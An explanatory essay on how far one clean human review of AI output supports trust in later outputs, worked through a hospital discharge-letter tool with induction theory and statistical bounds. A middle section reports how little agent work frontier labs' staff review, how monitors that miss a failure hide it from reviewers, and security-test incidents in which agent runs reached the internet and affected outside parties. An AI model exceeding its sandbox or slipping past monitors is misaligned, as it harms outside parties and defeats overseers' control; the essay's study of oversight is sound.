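# When one human review of an AI output justifies trust in later outputs

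## What a single review covers, and what is inferred from it

In human review of AI output, a person checks what an AI system has produced before anyone relies on it. AI systems produce far more than people can read, so reviewers usually check one or a few results and, if those are acceptable, let similar ones through unread. They are inferring that the unread results are acceptable too, and this inference can be wrong even when they checked the first results well.

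Suppose a hospital uses a language model, a program that generates text from instructions and source material, to draft discharge letters. When a patient leaves hospital, the letter gives their family doctor the diagnosis, treatment, current medicines and any follow-up appointments. A ward doctor checks one draft line by line against the patient's record and finds nothing wrong. The hospital will send about a thousand more such letters this month. Does this one review justify sending them unread?

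If a careful check takes ten minutes, checking all the letters would take about 167 hours, or roughly four weeks of full-time work for one doctor. But if a letter still lists a drug that the ward had stopped, and nobody catches the error, the patient may keep taking it. Although checking every letter and relying on a single review are both defensible, the doctor needs much more information than one letter provides to choose between them.

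### The terms

From here on, a review means a person's check of one AI output against a stated standard, ending in a verdict of acceptable or not. A review that finds no error is a clean review. The standard limits what the verdict covers. The ward doctor checked whether every statement in the letter agreed with the record, not whether the record was right. If a nurse had entered a wrong dose and the model copied it accurately, the letter would still pass.

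The later outputs are the thousand unreviewed letters to which the hospital would extend the doctor's verdict. The hospital would like to know their error rate, which is the share of outputs in a stated population that a correct review would reject. If twenty of the thousand letters deserve rejection, the error rate is 2%. The population must be stated because the same tool might get 1% of letters wrong on the surgical ward and 8% wrong for patients with kidney failure, so any single figure for the tool would depend on the mix of patients. The doctor's clean review does not reveal the error rate, because the letter she reviewed would most likely have been clean whether the rate was 2% or 20%.

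The configuration is everything that fixes how the system behaves: the model version, the instructions the hospital wrote for it, the tools it can use, such as a link to the laboratory's results, the data sources it draws on, and the sampling settings, which control how random its word choices are. The patient's record, which differs with every letter, is an input and not part of the configuration.

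Distribution shift is a difference between the cases on which people judged a system and the cases it handles later. For example, a hospital might try out its letter tool in July on patients in for planned operations, then rely on it in January, when the beds fill with elderly people with pneumonia. This is a distribution shift even if nobody has changed the software. Different kinds of shift have different effects on an earlier judgment.

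### Five assumptions

To get from "this letter is correct" to "the next thousand can go out unread", the hospital has to assume five things.

1. The verdict was correct. This fails if the doctor overlooked that the letter gives last year's dose of a blood thinner.
2. The reviewed output was typical of what the system produces. This fails if she happened to pick up the letter of a young man with a broken wrist and no regular medicines, while most patients on the ward take eight or nine.
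3. The configuration stays the same. This fails if the supplier installs a new model version overnight and the drafts stop listing allergies.
4. Later inputs and circumstances are similar. This fails if the ward begins to admit patients from another hospital, whose records arrive as scanned pages with the medicine list cut off.
5. The standard of acceptability has not changed. This fails if the health authority starts to require a kidney test result in every letter and the drafts, as good as ever by the old standard, leave it out.

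The inference depends heavily on the word "typical", which can mean two things. It can mean that the other letters resemble this one in quality. The conclusion then nearly follows, but the doctor can't tell from a single letter whether they do. Or it can mean only that she drew the letter at random from the whole pile. She can make sure of that herself, but it gives her only some evidence about the error rate and no guarantee about any particular letter.

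On the Monday, the hospital can have a second doctor check the verdict by reading the same draft, and can have the first doctor pick that draft at random instead of taking the one on top. But the configuration, the inputs and the standard can change on any later day, however careful the Monday review was. Somebody has to notice the change when it happens, and the letters may give little sign of it, since a draft with no allergy section looks much like a draft for a patient with no allergies.

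The inference also requires all five assumptions to hold. If a hospital is 90% sure of each and treats them as independent, it should be only 59% sure that all five hold (0.9^5). The assumptions are unlikely to be independent in a hospital, where a new reporting rule may well be the reason for a software update. However they depend on each other, the joint probability must lie between 50% and 90%, and it can never exceed the probability of the least certain assumption.

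The letters may still be good when an assumption fails, and the new model version may write better ones than the old. But the hospital has lost its reason to believe that the letters are good. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) base their account of when an institution may rely on an AI system largely on this distinction between being right and having grounds. They write mainly about systems that make claims about people, such as job applicants. They point out that even if a model accurately predicts how long employees stay, an employer who reads a low forecast as a sign of laziness still has no evidence of laziness.

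They divide the grounds into three kinds of validity. Construct validity concerns whether an output means what people take it to mean. Internal validity concerns whether the evidence supports the asserted relationship in the setting studied. External validity concerns whether that support extends to the people, circumstances, periods and workflows in which the system will be used. Most of what can go wrong after the ward doctor's Monday review concerns external validity. Construct validity matters earlier, when she chooses the standard for her review. Agreement with the record is easy to check, but the hospital may be treating it as if it meant that the family doctor can safely take over the patient's care.

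### One letter, a kind of letter, the whole tool

"It works", says the doctor to a colleague. The sentence fits at least three different approvals.

The reviewer may be approving a single output, such as a letter to be sent to a patient's family doctor. Her verdict then only has to be correct by the standard in force that day. How the AI is configured a month later doesn't affect it.

The reviewer may be approving a kind of task, so that the tool can draft discharge letters for her ward without anyone having to read them. That approval depends on all five assumptions.

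Or she may be approving a system. The hospital trusts the tool and soon also uses it to write referrals, answer patients' messages and suggest doses. The discharge letter would then have to be typical of work that nobody has looked at and that calls for different abilities. A clean summary of a patient's record, for example, is very weak evidence that the tool can choose the right dose.

People easily go from one of these approvals to another, but even much more evidence than one letter does not justify that step. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of a system that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. In a 2016 evaluation on existing images, it agreed closely with eye specialists. The disease also leaves visible marks on the retina, which is a medical reason to think the system was assessing the right thing. Mukundan and colleagues accept this as evidence that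 the system can detect the disease in such photographs, but not that it can guide referral or treatment in a particular clinic, where the image quality and patients may differ and the doctor may know things that no photograph contains. They propose permitting reliance within the scope of the evidence. If the justification later fails, the institution narrows the permitted use, gathers more evidence, withdraws the claim or reopens the decisions that depended on it.

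For the hospital, an approval of that sort might cover routine surgical discharge letters written by this model version under these instructions, until the letter form changes. This is better than approving the system because "it works", since anyone can tell when the approval has lapsed. Each added condition makes the inference safer, because the later letters are more like the reviewed one, but it also reduces the number of letters covered. With enough conditions, the approval covers only the letter the doctor has already read. A useful approval has to extend beyond the evidence, and the hospital must decide how far.

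### Why reading everything is not an option

The hospital could still avoid relying on this inference by having a doctor read every letter, though the tool would then save less time. The companies that build the most capable AI systems have largely lost the option of having a person check every output when they use AI for internal work.

AI agents do much of this work. These systems carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing and running code, with little or no direction. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (November 2026) estimated in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, that people review less than 0.01% of what these internal agents do. No company publishes that share, so they calculated it with an easily repeated division of numbers that OpenAI and Anthropic had released for other purposes.

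OpenAI's numbers date from March 2026. According to IT Brief UK, the company had monitored tens of millions of its agents' coding trajectories (a trajectory is the record of one agent's run) over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity and went to staff for review, and none triggered the highest level. One thousand is 0.01% of ten million and 0.001% of a hundred million, which is the range Pistillo and colleagues report for OpenAI. Many of the thousand were deliberate tests by OpenAI staff, so the share of ordinary work that reached a reviewer was even lower.

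Anthropic's share is smaller by a factor of ten or more. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* listed the oversight of agents among three things the public should be able to track. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, and the 50 or so with the highest priority go to a person. The blog rud.is (2026) found the same figure of 50 a week in Anthropic's August risk report. If 100,000 flags are one or two per thousand, the agents produce between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week, and people review between 0.00005% and 0.0001% of them. The total is an inference and could be off, but it would have to be a hundred times too high for the share to reach 0.01%.

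If the ward produces a thousand letters a month, reading 0.01% of them would mean reading about one letter every ten months. At Anthropic's rate, it would mean reading at most one letter every eighty-odd years.

These shares count only dedicated safety review, and for Anthropic they cover only its most-used internal platform. They leave out engineers who read an agent's code before using it, so they understate how much of the work people look at. It is hard to tell by how much, because the broader measures include much weaker human contact. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reports that, among outside customers who run agents through Anthropic's programming interface, 73% of the agents' individual actions had some form of human involvement, but that may be only a click. In the newsletter The AI Architect, mvidmar quotes two Anthropic posts that say users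 approve 93% and 97% of agents' requests for permission to act. Most requests may deserve approval, so these rates alone do not prove that users approved them without reading. But a person who clicks "approve" without reading has not carried out a review, and the log does not show whether the person read the request.

The ward doctor could have picked her letter at random, but Anthropic's 50 weekly transcripts are the ones that the monitors ranked as most worrying. If the ranking is good and people find nothing serious in a week's 50, that is rather reassuring about the millions ranked below them. But if the monitors can't detect some kind of failure, reviewers never see it, and clean reviews provide no information about it. The companies' trust in the unread work therefore rests mostly on the monitors, which somebody had to judge from a limited number of cases.

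Adding reviewers would help only to a limited extent. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, and Pistillo and colleagues cite its finding that sessions with Claude, its AI model, spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June that human code review had become the constraint on the company's work. At 50 flags a week, reviewers would need 100 weeks to get through an incident that set off 5,000. A single project can also produce more text than any staff could review. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow, used around 10,000 agents for 88 hours and produced text that would take one person some 3,500 to 4,500 years to read full-time.

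Even a search for misconduct by AI agents is now done this way. After several incidents in its security tests affected outside parties, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs that other runs had reached the internet. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Anthropic gave to Claude to review. At the ward doctor's ten minutes each, one person would have needed more than 750 working years to review them.

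## When one checked case is enough

In some fields, a single check can justify a conclusion about every other case. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill observed in *A System of Logic* that when a chemist reports the properties of a newly discovered substance, people accept after one experiment that all samples share them. If they want the experiment repeated, it is because they doubt that the chemist did it properly, not because they think another sample might behave differently. But Mill thought that all the black crows anyone had ever seen would not outweigh one reliable witness who had seen a grey one in an unexplored region.

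Mill asked why one instance is sometimes enough, while thousands sometimes establish so little. He wrote that whoever could answer this had solved the problem of induction, which is the problem of how observed cases can support conclusions about unobserved ones. He partly answered it himself by saying that what is true in one case is true in all cases of a certain description, and "the only difficulty is, to find what description". The ward doctor has this difficulty with the letter she found correct. The tool will presumably write another correct letter when the circumstances that made this one correct recur, but she doesn't know which circumstances those were. They might include the model version, the tidy record or the patient's lack of regular medicines.

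A large number of cases does not remove the difficulty. Europeans had seen only white swans for about three thousand years before they met black ones. Mill argued that people can infer that there are no exceptions from never having come across one only if they have reason to believe they would have heard of one. If a hospital has sent out a thousand letters without a complaint, that is evidence that the doses are right only if the family doctors would notice a wrong dose and write back.

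### Bismuth and wax

Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, takes up Mill's question by comparing two inferences. The first is that some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271 °C, so all samples of bismuth do. The second is that some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, so all samples of wax do. Both have the form "some A's are B's, therefore all A's are B's". Chemistry textbooks give the melting points of elements after measurements on a few samples, but generalizing from a few samples of wax would be reckless.

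The difference lies in the materials. Samples of an element are generally alike in their physical properties, so a chemist who knows that bismuth is an element can measure one sample and infer the properties of the others. "Wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, and no comparable fact holds for them. Norton calls the fact that licenses an inference its material postulate, and holds that every inductive inference depends on one, even if the person making the inference is unaware of it. He argues that the general rule can't be saved by adding the condition that the A's must be uniform, because unless the rule includes particular facts about bismuth or wax, "uniform" can only mean "such that the rule works", which is circular.

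Such a fact justifies inferences about some properties but not others. Marie Curie inferred from one sample of radium chloride that all radium chloride forms the same kind of crystals. *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* (Norton, 2025) argues that nineteenth-century discoveries about crystals justified her inference. Her sample was also in Paris, but nothing justified inferring that all radium chloride was there. Even a justified inference can have exceptions. Elements are only "generally" uniform because some, such as sulfur, come in several forms with different melting points. A letter tool would also come in more than one form if its supplier sent short records to a small model and long ones to a larger model under the same product name.

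Prior knowledge can therefore matter more than the number of cases. *The Laplace-Jaynes approach to induction* (Porta Mana, Månsson and Björk, 2007) illustrates this with a trickster's coin that always lands on the same side. Someone who doesn't know which side gives heads a probability of one half on the first toss, and after seeing that toss can predict all the others. If the same person has examined an ordinary coin and found it fair, they also start by giving heads a probability of one half, but they don't change it even after five tails in a row.

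The same arithmetic applies to a clean review. Let q be the share of outputs that are clean in the long run, and suppose that the outputs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, so that the checked one could as well have been any of the others. The probability that the next output is clean, given that the reviewed one was, is then

E(q²) / E(q)

where E stands for the average over the values q might have, weighted by how likely the hospital thinks each of them is. Suppose that before the review the hospital gives any one output an 80% chance of being clean. If it believes that the outputs are either all clean or all faulty, one clean review raises this to 100%. If it already knows that exactly 80% are clean, the review changes nothing. And if it thinks the tool equally likely to get 99% or 61% right, the figure rises to about 84.5%. The starting confidence and the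 evidence are the same each time, and the formula can't tell the hospital which of these beliefs to hold. As Porta Mana and colleagues remark, probability theory can express the sense in which events are "similar", but it can't supply it.

The assumption of exchangeability also needs a justification. *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (Huttegger, 2016) contrasts two views of it. In his early work, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought that rational people should assume exchangeability when they have no evidence about order. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti considered it a judgement that presupposes knowledge of the situation. De Finetti's view suits the hospital better, since ignorance of how letters differ is no reason to think them alike. He also allowed for cases that are exchangeable only within a type, as the results for men and for women may be in a medical trial.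 Similarly, letters might be exchangeable within the surgical ward and within the kidney ward, while a good surgical letter is only weak evidence about the kidney ward's letters.

### What "similar" leaves open

The hospital wants to extend the verdict to "similar" letters. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how little the word "similar" specifies by inventing a colour, grue. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before some future time t, or if it is blue and no one examines it before t. Every green emerald examined so far is also grue. Under the rule that generalises from some to all, these emeralds support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", although the two claims conflict for every emerald first examined after t.

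Goodman argued that "grue" can't be rejected just because its definition mentions a date. He added "bleen", which applies to things examined before t if they are blue and to all others if they are green. Someone who grew up with these two words would have to define "green" as grue before t and bleen afterwards, so the definition of "green" would include a date. The two pairs of definitions have the same form, so a rule based only on the form of an inference can't favor either pair. Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, replies that this symmetry holds only in contrived settings. Ordinarily, some facts distinguish green from grue, and people may use them when they infer.

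With emeralds, those facts support green, since nobody knows of anything that would happen to unexamined emeralds at t. The facts about software are less reassuring. Suppose we call a letter "fair-weather" if the tool drafts it before the supplier's next update and it is correct, or drafts it after the update and it is wrong. The letter the doctor reviewed is both correct and fair-weather. Letter tools do change on particular dates, so the hospital has to take this pattern seriously and ask the supplier about updates.

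Most bad generalisations don't need invented words. The letter the doctor reviewed is short, was written by this model and is about a routine patient. If she generalises to all letters by this model, she will send out a four-page letter about a man with kidney failure without reading it. If she generalises to all letters about routine patients, she will hold that letter back but might accept letters by another model. If she generalises to all short letters, she might accept a short letter about a patient with kidney failure. The reviewed letter fits all three descriptions equally well, so she can't tell from it which one to use.

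She also can't settle it by counting what the letters have in common. Goodman's *Seven Strictures on Similarity* treats each class a thing belongs to as one of its properties. In a universe of n things, any two of them then share exactly 2^(n−2) properties, so two discharge letters have no more in common than a discharge letter and any other object. Some properties must therefore count for more than others, and which ones do depends on who is comparing and why. Goodman imagines three glasses, one of water, one of hydrochloric acid and one of water with a drop of red dye. The water and the acid look alike, but to a thirsty person the two glasses of water are the similar pair. Likewise, a family doctor who prescribes from discharge letters needs the dose to be right. For that purpose, a clumsy letter with the right dose is more like the reviewed letter than a fluent one with the wrong dose,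 even though the fluent one may look just like it.

Goodman concludes that "is similar to" is "little more than a blank to be filled". Once the blank is filled, the word "similar" is no longer needed, so the hospital could just write "letters drafted by this model version from typed records, for patients with at most three medicines". It would still need a reason to expect letters that fit this description to be good. Norton calls this reason the material postulate.

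### How anyone knows the background facts

An obvious objection is that if one letter supports conclusions about others only when combined with some fact about how letters vary, the hospital must already know that fact, presumably from other letters. Learning it from those letters would have required another such fact, and so on. This resembles the problem, which philosophers trace to David Hume in the eighteenth century, that any attempt to justify induction either argues in a circle or never ends.

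Norton accepted in 2003 that tracing the fact behind an induction back to other facts creates a chain, but denied that the chain does any demonstrable harm. Someone who relies on a universal rule of induction has to justify it by a rule about rules, then justify that by a further rule, and so on, and nobody reasons like that. Scientists do ordinarily trace one fact back to others when asked why they believe something. Norton left open whether the chain might end in plain facts of experience or run in a circle, and claimed only that nobody had shown the ending to be fatal.

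Norton's later work gives a firmer answer. He argues that the facts of a science hold one another up like the stones of an arch. Radiocarbon dating, for example, supports the dates historians give to old objects by traditional methods, and those dates support the calibration of radiocarbon dating. An investigator may assume a licensing fact for the time being, as builders prop up an unfinished arch with scaffolding, but must then find independent support for it. Astronomers in the tradition of Ptolemy worked out the distances of the planets by assuming that the spheres carrying them were packed as closely as possible. Independent support for this assumption never came, and the inferences failed. Copernicus also had to start from a hypothesis, but Newton's mechanics later supported it.

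A sceptic can still ask what justifies the whole set of mutually supporting propositions. Norton answers that the justification is spread across an entire mature science, in which each main proposition has the support of many others. Even if this is convincing, a hospital with a new letter tool has little support of that kind. Norton points out that before modern chemistry, it was hard to know which properties of a substance would be the same in every sample. The hospital is in much the same position. It can check one letter carefully and still not know which of its good qualities other letters will share, and some of what it learns will go out of date with the next model version.

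The circles of support may also be too small. Suppose the hospital trusts the drafts because a second language model approves them, and trusts the second model because the drafts it approves look good. Both models could be missing the same stopped drug. Norton considers a circle harmful when it leaves the matter undecided, and he recommends looking for more evidence. Here, a doctor could check some of the letters that the second model approved.

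The theory is still useful in practice, because it turns a vague question into one that somebody can investigate. Instead of wondering whether one case is enough, the ward doctor can ask the IT department whether the same program produces the medicine list in every letter. Norton describes this as moving the risk out of the form of the inference and into a fact, where people can assess it and perhaps reduce it. When the fact and the observation together logically entail the conclusion, the only remaining risk is that the fact or the observation is wrong.

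### A script and a letter

AI output comes closest to this when people reuse it unchanged. Suppose the hospital asks the language model to write a short program that copies a patient's current medicines from the record into the letter. The doctor reviews the program on Monday by running it on one patient's record. The same code then produces the medicine list for all thousand letters, without further use of the language model. If the result depends only on the record, running the program again on Monday's record must give the same list.

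Monday's review may not hold for new patients. The script leaves out every medicine with a stop date, because the record uses stop dates to mark drugs the ward has discontinued. Monday's patient had nine medicines, two of them discontinued, and the script correctly listed the other seven. That review was sound for records in which every stop date had already passed. But on Wednesday a woman goes home halfway through a ten-day course of antibiotics. Her record gives a stop date in the following week, so the script leaves the antibiotic out of her letter. If 5% of patients go home with an unfinished course, the same error will make about fifty of the thousand letters wrong, even though the code hasn't changed.

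A reviewer who reads the code can do better than one who reads only the list. The line that drops medicines with stop dates applies to every patient, and someone who knows how the ward records antibiotics can spot the fault before it affects anyone. The reviewer would also see any instruction to behave differently after a certain date, which is about as close as a program comes to being grue. Reading the code this carefully probably takes both a programmer and a doctor. If each spends an eight-hour day on it, their sixteen hours come to about one minute per letter over a thousand letters, compared with ten minutes to check each letter in full.

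The discharge letter itself is different, because the model writes a new one for every patient. Reviewing Monday's letter therefore doesn't prove that Tuesday's is correct. For the woman with the antibiotics, the model may list the course correctly, leave it out, or list it without an end date, and it may do something else for the next patient like her. The doctor can read the hospital's instructions to the model, but these only describe what the hospital wants and don't determine what the model will write the way a line of code determines what the script will do.

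One good review can reveal much more about the script's later behaviour than about the model's, but that doesn't make the script more accurate. The model may well handle the antibiotics that the script gets wrong every time. The script's consistency also means that a mistake the reviewer overlooks will recur in every letter where the conditions for it are met.

Some features of the freshly written letters, like the melting point of bismuth, vary little from one case to the next. If the hospital's instructions tell the model to leave out allergies, nearly every letter will lack them, and the doctor can discover this from one letter. But if the model confuses milligrams with micrograms in one letter out of fifty, there is a 98% chance that a letter picked at random won't show it. One clean letter is therefore good evidence against faults that all the letters would share, but poor evidence against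 occasional ones. Because it can reveal shared faults, the first letter from a new tool is worth checking, just as manufacturers check the first part off a production line.

The hospital can also choose how much of each letter the model writes afresh. A script could fill in the medicines and appointments, leaving the model to write only the account of the patient's stay. If the model drafts a leaflet on wound care and a doctor approves it, the hospital can attach the same leaflet to hundreds of letters without anyone checking its text again, though somebody still has to decide which patients should get it. But scripts are rigid and do badly with cases that nobody foresaw.

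### Facts that would license the step

A hospital that wants to rely on one review should be able to name the fact that justifies doing so and explain how it knows that fact is true. The following facts are the most useful candidates.

| Fact | How the hospital could establish it |
|---|---|
| The script in use is the one the doctor reviewed | Compute a hash, a short code that in practice changes whenever the file does, at the review and compare it before each run |
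| The script's result depends only on the record | Read the code for any use of the clock, random numbers, outside services or a language model; fix the versions of the software it relies on |
| New records stay within what the reviewer considered | Write down the conditions, and have the script pass any record that breaks them to a person |
| A feature of the letters comes from something they all share | Trace it to the form or the instructions, change that source in a test, and see whether the feature changes in every test letter |
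| Letters of one kind are alike in a given respect | Review several letters of that kind, under more than one configuration |
| The reviewed letter was a random draw | Let a random number generator choose it from the complete list |

The random draw is the easiest of these to arrange, but it yields only probabilities. The facts about the script are ordinary software matters. The script's hash can mislead if the script sends part of the record to a language model each time it runs, perhaps to summarise the allergies. The hash will match every time, although the model writes new text for each patient.

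It is harder to establish that freshly written letters are alike in some respect. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007) use an example of Goodman's that shows what kind of evidence would help. Suppose someone draws one black marble from a new bag. On its own, this is weak evidence about the other marbles. But if they have already emptied several bags and found that some held only black marbles and the others only white, one marble is enough for a confident guess about the rest. The earlier bags showed how much the marbles in one bag vary, though not which colour the new bag would hold.

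For the hospital, each configuration of the letter tool corresponds to a bag. Suppose its doctors reviewed thirty letters under each of six earlier configurations. Each time, either all thirty letters had an allergy section or none did, while one or two of the thirty had wrong doses. When the supplier installs a seventh version, the doctors can tell fairly reliably from one letter whether the new drafts include allergies, but they learn almost nothing about whether the doses are right. The 180 reviews would have taken thirty hours at ten minutes each. The hospital is also assuming that letters vary under the seventh version as they did under the other six, which is a debt of the kind Norton describes. If the new version drafts each section separately and sometimes skips one, an allergy section in one letter no longer shows that the next letter will have one.

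## How much a run of clean reviews proves

A doctor who reads a random selection of the letters can calculate how much the clean ones prove about the rest. If the tool's error rate is r, each letter has a 1 − r chance of being clean, so k letters are all clean with probability (1 − r)^k. Ten letters would all be clean about 11% of the time at an error rate of 20%, and less than 3% of the time at 30%. Ten clean letters therefore give her good reason to doubt a rate of 30%, but not much reason to doubt 20%.

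Statisticians usually draw the line at a record that would occur one time in twenty. Setting (1 − r)^k equal to 0.05 and solving for r gives an upper bound on the error rate at 95% confidence:

1 − 0.05^(1/k)

Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/k when k is above about 30. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies the bound to AI drafts and credits it to a 1934 paper by Clopper and Pearson. In Lijo's worked example, someone needs 352 clean drafts to show that the error rate is below 0.85%, the point at which checking is no longer worthwhile.

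| Clean reviews (k) | Upper bound on the error rate | 3/k | Reading time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | no use | 10 minutes |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 59 | about 5% | 5.1% | 10 hours |
| 299 | about 1% | 1.0% | 50 hours |
| 2,995 | about 0.1% | 0.1% | 500 hours |

One clean letter rules out only error rates above 95%. A tool that got nine letters in ten wrong would pass a single review one time in ten. After that, each tenfold reduction in the upper bound on the error rate requires reading about ten times as many letters. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the doctor would have to read every letter the ward sends out for three months, and the supplier may well have replaced the model by then.

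If one of the 59 letters is bad, the bound rises from about 5% to about 7.8%. If the hospital had decided in advance to allow one error, it would have needed to review 93 letters to get a bound of 5%.

### What the 95% refers to

Suppose a hospital finds no errors in 59 letters and reports 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. The 95% confidence means that if the rate were above 5%, 59 clean letters in a row would occur at most 5% of the time. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains confidence in the same way for miles that driverless cars cover without a failure. The chance that the rate is below 5% may not be 95%, because it also depends on how common good tools are.

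Suppose a hospital picks a letter tool at random from a market where 99% of tools have an error rate of 6% and the other 1% have a rate of 1%. A tool with the 6% rate has a 2.6% chance of producing 59 clean letters in a row, and a tool with the 1% rate has a 55% chance. But tools with the 6% rate are 99 times as common, so if the hospital sees 59 clean letters, there is still an 82% chance that its tool's error rate is 6%, which is above the bound.

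An excellent tool and a mediocre one both get a bound of 25.9% after ten clean letters, so the bound isn't an estimate of either tool's error rate. It also applies to the average letter, so the hospital can't assume that a whole month of letters will be free of errors. At an error rate of 1%, the hospital should expect about ten bad letters in a thousand, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 23,000.

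Extending trust from single outputs to a long run needs even more care with AI agents. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers tests of whether an agent could carry out a dangerous four-step task. Suppose the testers start the agent ten times at each step and it fails every time. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the testers can be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the task stays below 1% over 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, they can be that confident for only ten attempts.

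Clean reviews distinguish some error rates better than others. One clean letter is about 1.2 times as likely at an error rate of 2% as at a rate of 20% (0.98/0.80). Ten clean letters in a row are 7.6 times as likely. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, does this calculation for tests that try to provoke harmful answers from a model. One widely used test set has 520 prompts. A model that gave harmful answers to 0.1% of such prompts would still pass all 520 about 59% of the time, so a clean result hardly distinguishes it from a model with half that rate. At a rate of 1%, a clean result would occur only 0.5% of the time. Kaur concludes that such tests are good evidence about common failures but not about rare ones. A wrong dose in one letter out of a thousand is a rare failure.

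### The chance that the next letter is right

To calculate the probability that the next letter is clean, the doctor needs a prior, which is how likely she thought each possible error rate was before she read any letters. Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the case in which every rate is equally likely. After one clean letter, the formula from the previous section, E(q²)/E(q), where q is the share of clean outputs, then gives a probability of (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3 that the next is clean. After n clean letters, Laplace's rule gives (n + 1)/(n + 2).

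Under the rule, if n letters have all been clean, the probability that the next z are all clean is (n + 1)/(n + z + 1). After one clean letter, the chance that the next thousand are all clean is 0.2%. After a thousand clean letters, it is still only about a half. Most people would be far more confident than that if the thousand letters had come from a fixed script. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023) trace two centuries of objections to this result in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*.

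In 1932 the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane gave the possibility of a perfect record some weight of its own. Suppose the doctor thinks there is a 50% chance that the tool is always right, and spreads the other 50% evenly over all possible rates. A tool that is always right was certain to produce a clean letter, while one from the other half had an average chance of a half. One clean letter therefore raises the probability that the tool is always right from 1/2 to 2/3. If it isn't always right, Laplace's rule applies, and the next letter is clean with probability

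2/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 8/9

The gap between the two priors is much larger for a whole month. Haldane's prior gives a 67% chance that the next thousand letters are all clean, compared with 0.2% under Laplace's.

A 50% prior probability that the tool is always right might be reasonable for a short script that a programmer has read. For a model that writes each letter from scratch, even 1% seems generous. Starting from 1%, one clean letter raises the probability that the tool is always right to about 2%, and the chance that the next thousand are all clean is barely higher. The nineteenth-century logician Augustus De Morgan, whom Wagenmakers and colleagues quote, anticipated Norton's point about bismuth and wax. He said that if we already believe in uniform laws, one instance can count for as much as many would without that belief.

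A prior can also be too firm for one review to change it much. Suppose the doctor expects 80% of letters to be right because she remembers about 80 good ones out of 100. One more good letter makes that 81 out of 101, or 80.2%. If her 80% had been a guess with the weight of a single letter, the same review would have raised it to 90%.

### Correlation between letters

A single formula covers all these cases. Let p be the doctor's probability, before any review, that a letter is right, and let ρ be the correlation between two letters: 0 if knowing about one is no help in predicting the other, and 1 if both are always right or both always wrong. By the definition of correlation, the probability that both are right is p² + ρp(1 − p). Dividing by p, the probability that the first is right, gives

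P(next right | one right) = p + ρ(1 − p)

If the doctor's starting confidence p is 0.8, one clean review raises the probability for the next letter to 0.82 when the correlation ρ is 0.1, and to 0.98 when ρ is 0.9. The increase is ρ times the gap between the starting confidence and certainty.

| What the doctor believes beforehand | p | ρ | After one clean letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every error rate is equally likely (Laplace) | 50% | 0.33 | 66.7% |
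| Half the weight on "always right" (Haldane) | 75% | 0.56 | 88.9% |
| The tool gets either 99% or 61% right | 80% | 0.23 | 84.5% |
| She remembers 80 good letters out of 100 | 80% | 0.01 | 80.2% |

ρ can be high even if the letters don't influence one another. As with the trickster's coin, it is enough that the doctor thinks the tool is either very good or very bad and doesn't know which. A higher ρ also means that an error in the reviewed letter makes the next one less likely to be right. The probability that the next letter is right falls to p(1 − ρ), which is 0.72 for a correlation of 0.1 and 0.08 for a correlation of 0.9.

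She can't learn ρ from the letter she is reading, but reviews of earlier configurations can help her estimate it. Someone who says that one good letter convinced them is mostly reporting a belief about ρ, and the basis for that belief is worth checking.

### What breaks the calculation

All of this assumes that the letters the doctor read and those she didn't are exchangeable. De Finetti proved that an endless exchangeable series behaves as if each case were drawn independently at one fixed but unknown rate, so it makes sense to put a prior on the error rate. Wagenmakers and colleagues cite a result that limits the inaccuracy of this approximation to 4k/n for k letters from a finite series of n. Choosing letters at random from one pile makes the read and unread letters in that pile exchangeable, but it doesn't make them exchangeable with next month's letters.

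Hand-picking which outputs to review breaks exchangeability. Suppose the doctor prefers short letters, which make up 60% of the pile and are all correct, while 20% of the long ones are wrong. She can read 59 short letters, find no errors and report an upper bound of 5% on the error rate, when the true rate for the pile is 8%. Reading more short letters would only make her more confident in the wrong figure. Kaur points out that a clean result on one population sets no limit on the error rate in another unless something links the two. In practice, the link is often doubtful. When Kaur compared two standard test sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries.

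Stopping when the record looks good is harder to spot. The doctor may stop early in a run with no errors, provided she reports the bound for the number of letters she has read. Changing the plan after an error is a problem. Suppose she plans to read 59 letters, finds an error in one, and continues to 93 because one error in 93 also gives a bound of 5%. Either plan alone would pass a tool with a 5% error rate about 5% of the time, but switching between them passes it 7.5% of the time. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give the general rule that anyone who chooses the number of tests or the passing standard after seeing results has to recalculate the error probability for the combined procedure.

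A clean run proves even less if the doctors restart the count after each error, because they will eventually reach 59 clean letters in a row at any error rate below 100%. At a rate of 5%, this would take about 390 letters on average, including about twenty bad ones that would be missing from the final report.

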